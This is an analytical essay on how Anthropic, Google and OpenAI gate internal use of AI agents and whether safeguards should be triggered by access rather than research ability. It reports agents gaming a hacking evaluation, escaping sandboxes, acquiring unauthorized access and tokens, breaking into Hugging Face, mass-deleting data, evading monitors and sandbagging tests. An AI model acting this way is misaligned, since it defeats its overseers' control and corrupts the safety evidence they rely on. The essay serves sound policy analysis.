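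The case also matters for safety evidence, because the agents were trying to falsify a test that OpenAI uses to choose safeguards. Success would have made the model look better at hacking than it was, which would probably have led to stricter safeguards. Similar cheating on a test of whether a model behaves well could lead to looser safeguards.

### Whether a coding agent would do the same

A coding agent on an ordinary engineering task would probably behave this way less often. ExploitGym asks agents to hack software, and many of its tasks may be impossible, whereas an engineer's bug usually has a solution. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. In addition, OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents. The 700 attackers are therefore a poor basis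 for estimating how often coding agents misbehave.

But the behaviour had started on ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to break through the software service to reach the internet. The first message on the board came from an agent looking for a protein database. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded it. Coding agents also run into missing files and broken tools, and a model that has learned to get around such problems may do so wherever it works.

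Other companies have had related incidents, also during testing. Meta and Anthropic have both said that their models hacked real systems in pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

IT Brief UK describes a smaller incident at OpenAI that came closer to everyday work. A model in internal use was told to report its results only in Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed a benchmark's public instructions and posted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up at the same point, so the greater persistence that makes agents more useful for long engineering tasks also made this one harder to contain.

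## Why research automation became the trigger, and the case for using access instead

Anthropic started with a different trigger. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company would have tightened its safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. Roughly, this means it could copy itself, acquire resources such as computing power, and keep running without human help.

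In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this threshold to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic said it had originally wanted to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". It had since decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for the next level of protection.

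The same update added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic said such a model might cause progress so rapid and unpredictable that the company couldn't evaluate new risks in time, and might also be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. The update's changelog doesn't list sabotage as a reason.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined gain from more computing power and better algorithms. Two months later, while explaining why it was narrowing its security standard, Anthropic wrote that the threat at the lower level was mostly AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage".

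By then the research threshold served both as a warning of runaway progress and as a proxy for a model's ability to sabotage the company from inside. Anthropic didn't explain why research ability should stand in for sabotage ability, but its reasoning was probably that a model able to do a junior researcher's job can work alone for long periods and understands experiments well enough to corrupt them subtly. The company would presumably also give such a model plenty of access so that it could do the work.

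In 2024 it was reasonable to expect that AI agents would gain access to company systems at about the same time as they became able to automate research, but access came first. Agents write most of Google's new code but have not significantly accelerated its AI progress. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for model training and security work while judging it to be below the research-automation threshold.

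OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously tracked a single category called "model autonomy". Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave AI self-improvement its own category and thresholds, and moved autonomous replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) to a list of topics for further research. OpenAI thought the threat models for those two abilities were not yet mature enough for thresholds.

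### How the companies define the threshold

The three companies now use these definitions.

| Company and level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first condition | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
| Anthropic, second condition | AI progress is running, or is about to run, at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
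| Google, acceleration level | The company has used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has substantially accelerated from historical rates |
| Google, automation level | The model can do all the work of any one Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
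| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it meets either condition. To illustrate the second, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

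In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could have meant doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress, which is much more demanding, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. A model could therefore double what every researcher at the company gets done and still be below the threshold.

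Anthropic revised the definition again in July 2026. It had discussed whether a model would cross the threshold if AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate was steady or falling, and decided that it would not. Suppose the yearly gain in Anthropic's example would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools, perhaps because computing power had become harder to buy, and the tools brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but the company wouldn't meet the second condition, which also requires it to beat the fastest sustained rate it achieved before AI contributed much.

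The revision makes sense if the purpose is to detect self-reinforcing progress, which Anthropic says is its aim, though it says the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the revision makes the threshold a worse proxy for sabotage risk. Agents in this hypothetical company would be doing much of the research and would have ample opportunity to corrupt it, yet whether the company met the threshold would depend on how fast the rest of the industry's inputs were growing.

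Google's acceleration level applies to a model that the company "has used" to accelerate development, so Google can fully confirm that a model has reached it only after extensive internal use, which its internal safety reviews are supposed to govern. However, Google sets alert thresholds a little below its Critical Capability Levels to give some warning. It can also use evidence about its own rate of progress, which is sensible because outsiders are unlikely to put more effort than Google into using its models for AI research.

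OpenAI's Critical level would come very late as a safeguard against sabotage. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress before meeting that condition. The alternative condition, a superhuman research scientist, could come sooner, but OpenAI doesn't specify a test for it. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had worked out adequate safeguards, while the High level requires only stronger security controls. OpenAI attached its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use to its cybersecurity threshold instead.

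### Why ordinary internal use had no gate

The companies have never given one overall explanation for leaving most internal use ungated, but their policies suggest several reasons. The companies state some of these, and the rest are inferences.

One reason is that AI companies designed much of their safety frameworks around outsiders misusing a model. If a Google model reaches a threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external use. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to handle misuse by its own staff at those levels. Google also requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but conducts its risk process at other stages "as appropriate".

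Anthropic made a similar distinction in October 2024. Models that needed ASL-3 deployment protections had to pass intensive adversarial testing before general release, but for internal use and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic required access controls and monitoring instead.

This approach is reasonable for misuse, because a company has vetted its employees, can dismiss them, and has far fewer of them than customers. The approach doesn't help much when the danger comes from the model, which behaves according to its training whether or not the user is trustworthy. Internal use may even be more dangerous in that case, because trusted staff can give an agent access that no customer could.

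Another reason is that OpenAI sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that it can build tests that closely track the potential for harm. Its list of topics for further research includes "undermining safeguards", which covers deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code over time. This closely resembles sabotage by a coding agent. OpenAI says topics on the list either can't yet be rigorously measured or don't cause severe harm directly but could weaken defences against other risks. Sabotage seems to fit both descriptions.

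OpenAI's criteria also require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Sabotage would often fail that test too, because a company can usually repair the damage if it finds the sabotage early. But undetected sabotage could contribute to much worse harm.

AI research, by comparison, looked fairly easy to measure. Anthropic says it concentrates on AI research because capabilities there are easier to assess than in fields such as energy or robotics. But this advantage has shrunk. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold had become more subjective than it would like. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company replaced some of its older self-improvement tests because models were close to the maximum score on one test, and because another contained problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Companies chose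 this threshold partly because they could measure it, so the case for it is weaker when they no longer measure it well.

The third reason, cost, is partly an inference. Google writes about balancing safety against innovation, but the best figures on the cost of internal safeguards come from OpenAI after the July 2026 break-ins, long after the companies had chosen their thresholds. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Companies that expected anything like this had a strong incentive to reserve such measures for the most advanced models.

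The final factor is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence over the outcome. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google says that some protections have much less social value if only one company adopts them. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and still protects its models better than the rival does.

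The competition argument applies most strongly to measures that stop or delay a model, and to dangers that a rival's model could cause anyway. It applies much less to sabotage. A developer that stops its agents from corrupting its training code gets much of the benefit whatever its rivals do, because it would otherwise be relying on the corrupted work. It would still have some incentive to spend too little on prevention, since outsiders would bear most of the harm in a catastrophe. But rivals' inaction is a poor reason for a developer to leave its monitoring code open to unsupervised changes.

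### The case for a trigger based on access

An access-based trigger would impose duties when a company gives an agent certain permissions, regardless of how good the agent is at research. These might include permission to change training code, run the evaluations that inform safety decisions, edit monitoring systems, or start large jobs on computers that hold model weights.

Companies already restrict employees' access according to what someone could do with it, and then take trustworthiness and skill into account. A new engineer doesn't get administrator access just for being brilliant, and a mediocre engineer who has it can do a lot of damage.

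Access is also easier to check than capability. A company can usually look up which credentials it has issued to an agent, but it may learn that a model can automate research only after months of use and argument. The company also controls access directly and can change it quickly. If it can't yet show that an agent is safe with permission to edit training code, it can withhold that permission and let the agent work on other things. It is harder to respond this way when a model crosses a capability threshold, because the company can't easily remove an ability from a model it has already trained.

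Critics who want access to be the trigger could keep most of the language in Google's and Anthropic's existing definitions and remove or lower the capability conditions. Google defines "high-risk internal deployment" as use by its employees that could enable severe threats, and gives building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research as examples. Anthropic's category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings refers to access and reliance. But Google reviews high-risk internal use only for models that reach one of its capability levels, and Anthropic's category also has conditions about autonomy and subterfuge.

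Anthropic has in effect conceded part of the argument for using access. Its 2025 policy required the company to make a case about misaligned models once a model reached the research threshold. Its current policy treats sabotage as a separate category, based largely on access and reliance. The research threshold therefore no longer serves one of its two purposes at Anthropic, the company that has described this proxy most clearly. But some of Anthropic's stronger promises still depend on research automation. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development until it has a strong safety argument, but only for models that have crossed the research threshold or are about to.

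A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows another weakness of capability triggers. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Critics said that the rating required safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, and that OpenAI had failed to put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models …*).

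OpenAI's framework supports either reading. It requires the safeguards at the High level without mentioning autonomy, but the description of the risk beside that requirement refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that reaching High in cybersecurity "probably" triggered the safeguards. The disagreement mattered because, under OpenAI's reading, the company could use, on a large scale and without those safeguards, a model with dangerous hacking skills until someone had also established that the model could work alone for long enough.

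The agents that broke into Hugging Face operated for days. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that they clearly had long-range autonomy. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it said its framework required internal safeguards because of the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously. This is consistent with the company's earlier reading.

An access trigger would have avoided the argument about autonomy. In February, OpenAI could have checked its own records to see whether GPT-5.3-Codex was working on sensitive systems. People could still disagree about, for instance, which systems are sensitive and how much use counts as "large-scale", but they would be arguing about facts the company can look up rather than what a model might be able to do in untested circumstances.

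### Whether the trigger would catch too many models

The most obvious objection to a trigger based purely on access is that it would apply to nearly every coding agent. Companies gave these agents access to important systems well before they were capable enough to pose a serious threat. Anthropic's narrower category covers Mythos Preview and some earlier models, and a pure access trigger would probably also cover models from 2025 whose risk the company assessed as very low. A company could fairly ask why its next model should be subject to a rule that would have required elaborate precautions for models that turned out to be harmless.

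This argument has some merit. A safety case takes skilled people a long time to write and check, and those people could often be improving the monitoring instead. If every minor agent needed a safety case, the cases could become paperwork that nobody reads.

But the objection assumes that every model that meets the trigger would face the same duties. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests a better arrangement, in which the duties grow with the risk. When sabotage first becomes plausible, the developer can make a simple safety argument that rests mostly on the model's limitations. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't do irreversible damage, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

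For an early coding agent, the duty might amount to a page or two explaining what the agent can reach and why it's too unreliable to do lasting harm there. That is little work for finding out who has given agents access to what. Anthropic wrote sabotage reports on several models that it judged to be below its research threshold. The one on Opus 4.6 didn't find a serious risk of catastrophe, but it was worth writing because it disclosed that the model had aggressively acquired authentication tokens during early internal use.

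The duties could also grow with access. For example, a company might need only logs and ordinary code review for an agent that maintains an internal website. Before letting an agent start training runs, it might have to test its monitors with planted faults and show that they catch a minimum share. For an agent that can change the monitors themselves, it might need approval from people outside the team that wants to use the agent. The requirements for the same model could therefore differ from job to job.

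This would also reduce the cost. If monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, monitoring all internal use adds 20% to the computing bill. If a tenth of that use involves sensitive access, monitoring only that tenth adds 2%. The actual increase would depend on the work, since OpenAI says its own overhead varies a lot between training and evaluation. Still, a company could much more easily justify the smaller increase, which would cover the agents that can do the most damage.

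### Whether weaker models can do damage unnoticed

A better objection is that access doesn't matter much if the model is too clumsy to exploit it. Anthropic's threat model is mainly about sabotage that goes unnoticed, and its tests suggest that Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have struggled to keep a plan secret. If such models can't hide what they do, the company will catch them and repair the damage. On this view, companies should wait until a model is skilled enough to deceive them, and a research threshold is one way to guess when that will happen.

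This is a good argument for taking ability into account, but not for using research ability in particular. Astra is the clearest example. OpenAI tested it on 41 bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI says was below the score that would indicate High capability in self-improvement. Yet when testers told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. It could also deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected.

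Astra had some ability to sabotage unnoticed despite falling below the indicative score on the research-debugging test. This counts against the objection that a model below the research threshold would lack that ability, even though the testers had instructed Astra to evade the monitors. In other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was concealing its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

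A company that is worried about stealth should test for it. Google has moved in this direction with its new lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. But a model that is good at deception may hide that ability during testing, which is another reason not to make every precaution depend on these tests.

Whether an agent's actions go unnoticed also depends at least as much on who is watching as on the model, which the objection overlooks. OpenAI's responders knew about the agents' message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's monitor correctly flagged the mass deletions by Mythos Preview, but neither warning reached anyone who would act on it. Neither failure required a model good at hiding. A weak model in a badly monitored setting can do more lasting damage than a strong one in a well-monitored setting, and a capability threshold doesn't account for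 that difference in monitoring.

Some harms can't be repaired, however quickly they are detected. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a stolen secret or take back private data from another company's servers. The risk of such harms depends on whether the agent could cause them before somebody stopped it.

### Access on paper and access in practice

A harder problem for an access trigger is that an agent's official permissions may not match what it can reach. Before the July break-ins, some of OpenAI's agents had gained internet and administrator access that nobody had given them. A rule based on official permissions would have classified those agents as low risk.

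OpenAI was already using something like an access trigger when this happened. Before July 2026 it concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs because, as OpenAI explained in August, they "combine advanced model capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems" and networks. That was a sensible way to rank the risks, but it left gaps in coverage, including the evaluations that went wrong. OpenAI was looking at the access it had intended to give, and its models were capable of getting more, so the gaps don't show that access was the wrong thing to look at.

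A workable trigger would therefore have to count what an agent could reach if one of the barriers around it failed. This might be only slightly more than its permissions allow if the model has little hacking skill, but it might include most systems on the same network for a model like Astra. Capability, mainly in cybersecurity, still matters to the assessment because it affects how widely the company should draw the boundary around an agent, though not whether the agent needs one.

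This also makes the trigger harder to apply. A company could split a powerful agent's permissions among several agents that each look weaker, and those agents might recombine the permissions if they can exchange messages. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people add them to get a job done and rarely remove them afterwards. Someone would have to check the actual configuration regularly, ideally by trying to break out of it, because an annual list of approved uses would soon be wrong.

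These difficulties count against relying on access alone, but they are weak reasons to keep research automation as the trigger for duties about sabotage, because a company learns even less from it about what an agent can reach. Research automation remains a reasonable warning of progress that may outrun a company's ability to assess its models, which was Anthropic's original reason for adopting it, and a company could keep it for that purpose alongside an access trigger. Anthropic writes in its description of the research threshold that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same duties.

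## What company frameworks now require below the threshold

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have some rules for internal use of models below a research-automation threshold. Anthropic mostly commits to reporting on such models after it starts using them. Google requires approval before some internal uses, but only for models that may be able to evade its oversight. OpenAI's firmest rule depends on a model's hacking ability, and its newer framework covers internal use only "in some cases".

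We can't tell from three companies' rules what most of the industry requires, because nine others, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, have published their own frameworks.

| Rule | What triggers it | Before or after internal use starts | Who decides | Who outside sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance and extensive access, plus some capacity for autonomy and subterfuge | After | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, in a redacted Risk Report |
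| Anthropic, analysis between Risk Reports | Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public | After, within 30 days of the determination | Anthropic | The public |
| Anthropic, external review | A request from its trust (below the threshold, nothing else makes a review mandatory) | After | The trust | The reviewer, and sometimes the public |
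| Google, no capability level reached | Nothing | No duty | Nobody | No required disclosure |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness | Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Before high-risk internal use, then periodically | "The appropriate governance function" | No required disclosure |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers | Unspecified cases of internal use | Approval for internal use "where applicable" | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The public, usually at launch |
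| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Hacking ability and, on OpenAI's reading, long-range autonomy | Before large-scale internal use | OpenAI, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | The public, usually at launch |

### What Anthropic has to report

Anthropic's category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends more directly than the other triggers on what a model can access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) called the category "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" and used the same conditions. When a model meets them, Anthropic plans to use its Risk Reports to describe the model's capabilities and propensities, the company's monitoring and the overall risk. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its AI systems won't commit such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may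 get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Anthropic used to promise that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 rewrite dropped this commitment. The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports and the sabotage category.

Anthropic's rules now cover more models but require less for each. A model can enter the new category long before it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic must then describe the risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but it can do both after the agent has started work.

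Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company had publicly deployed on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or research automation than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

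This schedule allows long delays. Suppose a report covers models in use on 1 January and comes out on 31 January. If another model comes into use on 2 January, Anthropic could leave it for the next report, which might not appear until the end of July. The rule about analysis between reports is meant to prevent this, but it applies only if Anthropic determines that the model qualifies.

Still, Williams and Freund welcome the coverage of internal models, and say that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Covering internal models proved useful in the August 2026 report, where Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model that it had no plans to release and that Axios described as apparently more powerful than Mythos. A reporting rule based only on release would not have covered Model 2.

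Anthropic also commits to following the safety practices it describes in a Risk Report or reporting noteworthy departures, so it can weaken a practice if it reports the change. This rule should produce disclosures like the August report's account of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which thezvi lists among its process failures.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report and decide how it affects development and deployment. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. The board and the trust need to approve a report only if a major part of Anthropic's case for proceeding is that other companies' models make much of the risk unavoidable.

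Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may require approval before a model is used internally. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which could include a decision to start using a model internally, but Anthropic doesn't define "relevant". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the company's review process before internal deployment, so it does review models in some way, but the policy sets no standard that a model must meet in that review.

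### When outsiders review the reports

The policy requires external review only if the Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can judge whether the public version leaves out that much.

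Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, whatever the abilities of the models it covers. This is the only way the policy can require an external review for a model below the threshold, and the results may stay private. Before the trust gained this power, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact.

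The terms of a mandatory review are fairly good. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their findings. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, which normally gets it after the chief executive has approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the external review before the board's. Even then, reviewers couldn't stop the company from using a model.

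As another check, Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Until July, the policy required sharing it with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

Anthropic has invited more outside scrutiny than this minimum. For the April assessment of Mythos Preview, it said it would give some external reviewers the redacted text and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. METR later examined part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's threshold already.

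Readers can't easily judge that disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

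METR's review covered research automation but not the August report's section on misaligned models, which deals with sabotage by internal agents.

### The Mythos Preview timeline

Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day that version 3.0 of its policy took effect. On 7 April, 42 days later, Anthropic published its assessment of the model's alignment risks. Version 3.0 gave the company 30 days to publicly discuss the risks of a qualifying internal model. But those 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model qualified, and the policy set no deadline for that determination.

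According to the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, if Anthropic had determined on the first day that Mythos Preview qualified, its deadline would have been 25 March, and it would have been 13 days late. If it made that determination on 9 March or later, or never made it, it didn't break this rule.

It's also unclear whether Mythos Preview qualified. At the time, an internal model qualified if it posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Anthropic had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which argued that "significant" referred to the increase over earlier models, so Mythos Preview probably qualified. The author thought "significant" could instead mean a large increase in absolute terms, in which case a model whose risk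 was still "very low" might not qualify.

Mythos Preview would have qualified automatically if Anthropic had been using it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The author guessed that Anthropic would deny using it this way, but thought the claim would not be too far-fetched because the company used the model extensively as an autonomous agent.

The author was more confident in a complaint about a different rule, which required Anthropic to publish a discussion when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive security work. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and many of the project's partners had already been using the model for several weeks. More than 40 other organisations also received access. The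 author saw no principled reason to count these organisations' access as public deployment but not the partners' earlier access.

One commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means the general public can use the model, and the public couldn't use this one. Others pointed out that Anthropic itself had cited the rule on releases when explaining why it published the April assessment. Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the post publicly.

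The commenter's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "public", but it would let a company give a powerful model to the firms that run much of the world's software without triggering the rule for public models. The rule for internal models might not apply either.

Anthropic may well have complied with the wording of the 30-day rule, but that reflects the weakness of the rule more than the company's conduct. The rule offers the least protection when a company understands its model least. Anthropic has admitted that it didn't know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first deployed the model internally. It could hardly have determined that the model qualified until it knew, and the agents were already working in the meantime.

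Anthropic has since revised the test. An internal model now meets it if the model's risks from misalignment or research automation significantly exceed those of every model for which the company has publicly analysed such risks. The 30 days still start when the company makes its determination, and it still has no deadline for doing so.

The post suggested requiring the determination before internal use starts. This would be a modest requirement, because Anthropic would have to run at least some of its sabotage tests before giving a model access but wouldn't necessarily have to withhold access because of the results. It could slow useful early testing, though an exception for small trials without sensitive permissions would avoid most of that delay.

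The author thought much of the dispute was nitpicking, but saw it as evidence about whether Anthropic could reliably follow its own checklist. The company will have to make much harder judgements than whether a release was public.

### Google's level for stealth

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a gate for some models below its research-automation levels, which applies at the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, one of Google's Tracked Capability Levels. A model reaches this level if it can discover and use details of its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

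Google must then assess the remaining risk periodically, including from high-risk internal deployments. Such a deployment can go ahead only after the company's "appropriate governance function" finds the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It requires a full safety case only at the higher Critical Capability Levels.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is one of the better parts of the definition, because it means a model can reach the level while Google is still unsure whether it would undermine human control. But Google doesn't specify which tests would determine whether a model would do so. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls the definition vague and argues that this is probably the most important of the new levels to get right.

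Google can also clear a model at this level without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm. This is sensible in principle, because a model with no inclination to evade oversight is less dangerous than one that has it. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both discovered unwanted behaviour during internal use that their earlier tests had missed. Google could make the same mistake if it based an approval only on propensity tests.

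If a model reaches none of the levels in Google's framework, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The framework then requires no internal review, even if the model has permission to change training code.

This rule depends heavily on accurate and timely tests. Google requires a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, but not before its first internal one. It does check various versions of a model after training for meaningful capability gains, and it may run lighter versions of its tests. These checks could show before release that a model is approaching the stealth level. But Google sets formal alert thresholds, designed to give advance warning, only for the Critical Capability Levels.

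Google also tells outsiders little about these decisions. It aims to inform the relevant authorities if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it states no such aim for the stealth level. The GovAI analysis welcomes the earlier levels but criticises Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

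### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. It uses the Preparedness Framework to manage the risks it considers most serious, and it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal use, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. OpenAI doesn't say which cases.

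That framework has three tiers for loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. At Tier 1, a model can finish complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection. For example, it might plant software flaws that survive expert review. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion.

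OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. It doesn't attach particular safeguards to any tier, but it considers the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use "where applicable". It records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might stop being valid. The requirement to record those conditions is useful because a change in an agent's permissions could be one of them.

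There is a wide gap between the first two tiers. When instructed to, OpenAI's Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors and could do badly on tests without being caught. This exceeds Tier 1 but falls short of the reliable evasion in Tier 2. A model in this gap could still do damage that nobody noticed. Google's wording would probably cover such a model earlier, because it requires Google to act when it can't rule out the danger. OpenAI might do the same, since it says it has treated models as crossing capability thresholds when it couldn't rule this out.

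The Preparedness Framework's rule for models with High cybersecurity ability is firmer because it requires safeguards for large-scale internal use, whereas Google's cybersecurity threshold triggers no deployment safeguards for internal use. The July 2026 break-ins, in which OpenAI's agents used their hacking skills from inside the company, are a good argument for requiring such safeguards.

OpenAI publishes its risk assessments in system cards and similar reports when it launches a model, so it may never publish one for a model that stays inside the company. Anthropic's rules are better in this respect because a Risk Report can cover an internal model even if the company never plans to release it.

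### One agent under the three frameworks

Suppose each company builds the same model and lets it write changes to training code. The model is a strong software engineer but hasn't noticeably sped up AI research. A person reviews every change before merging it, and the company doesn't plan to release the model.

At Anthropic, the model would probably fall under the category for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings if the company relied on it heavily and the model had some capacity for subterfuge. Anthropic would have to discuss the model publicly only after determining that its risks significantly exceeded those the company had already analysed. If the model seemed about as risky as Mythos Preview, it might not need its own analysis. The Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't clearly require anything before the model started editing code.

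Google would deem the risk acceptable if the model was below the stealth level. At or above that level, Google would require approval before a high-risk internal deployment. The work would probably count as one if the agent was helping to automate AI research.

OpenAI would need to know how good the model was at hacking. If the model was rated High in cybersecurity and could work for long periods without human help, large-scale internal use would require safeguards against misalignment. Otherwise, the loss-of-control tiers might apply, but only if this was one of the cases in which OpenAI's framework covers internal use.

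If the company then lets the agent merge its own changes without human review, a bad change can reach the next training run unseen, even though the model is no more capable. Anthropic's category takes this into account because its definition includes reliance and access, but Anthropic would still only have to report. Google's requirements would not change for a model below the stealth level.

One OpenAI rule might help with this second situation. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI will update its published safety report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. One example it gives is when a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. This is close to an access trigger, but the phrase could refer mainly to products, and the update could come after the agent has received its new permissions.

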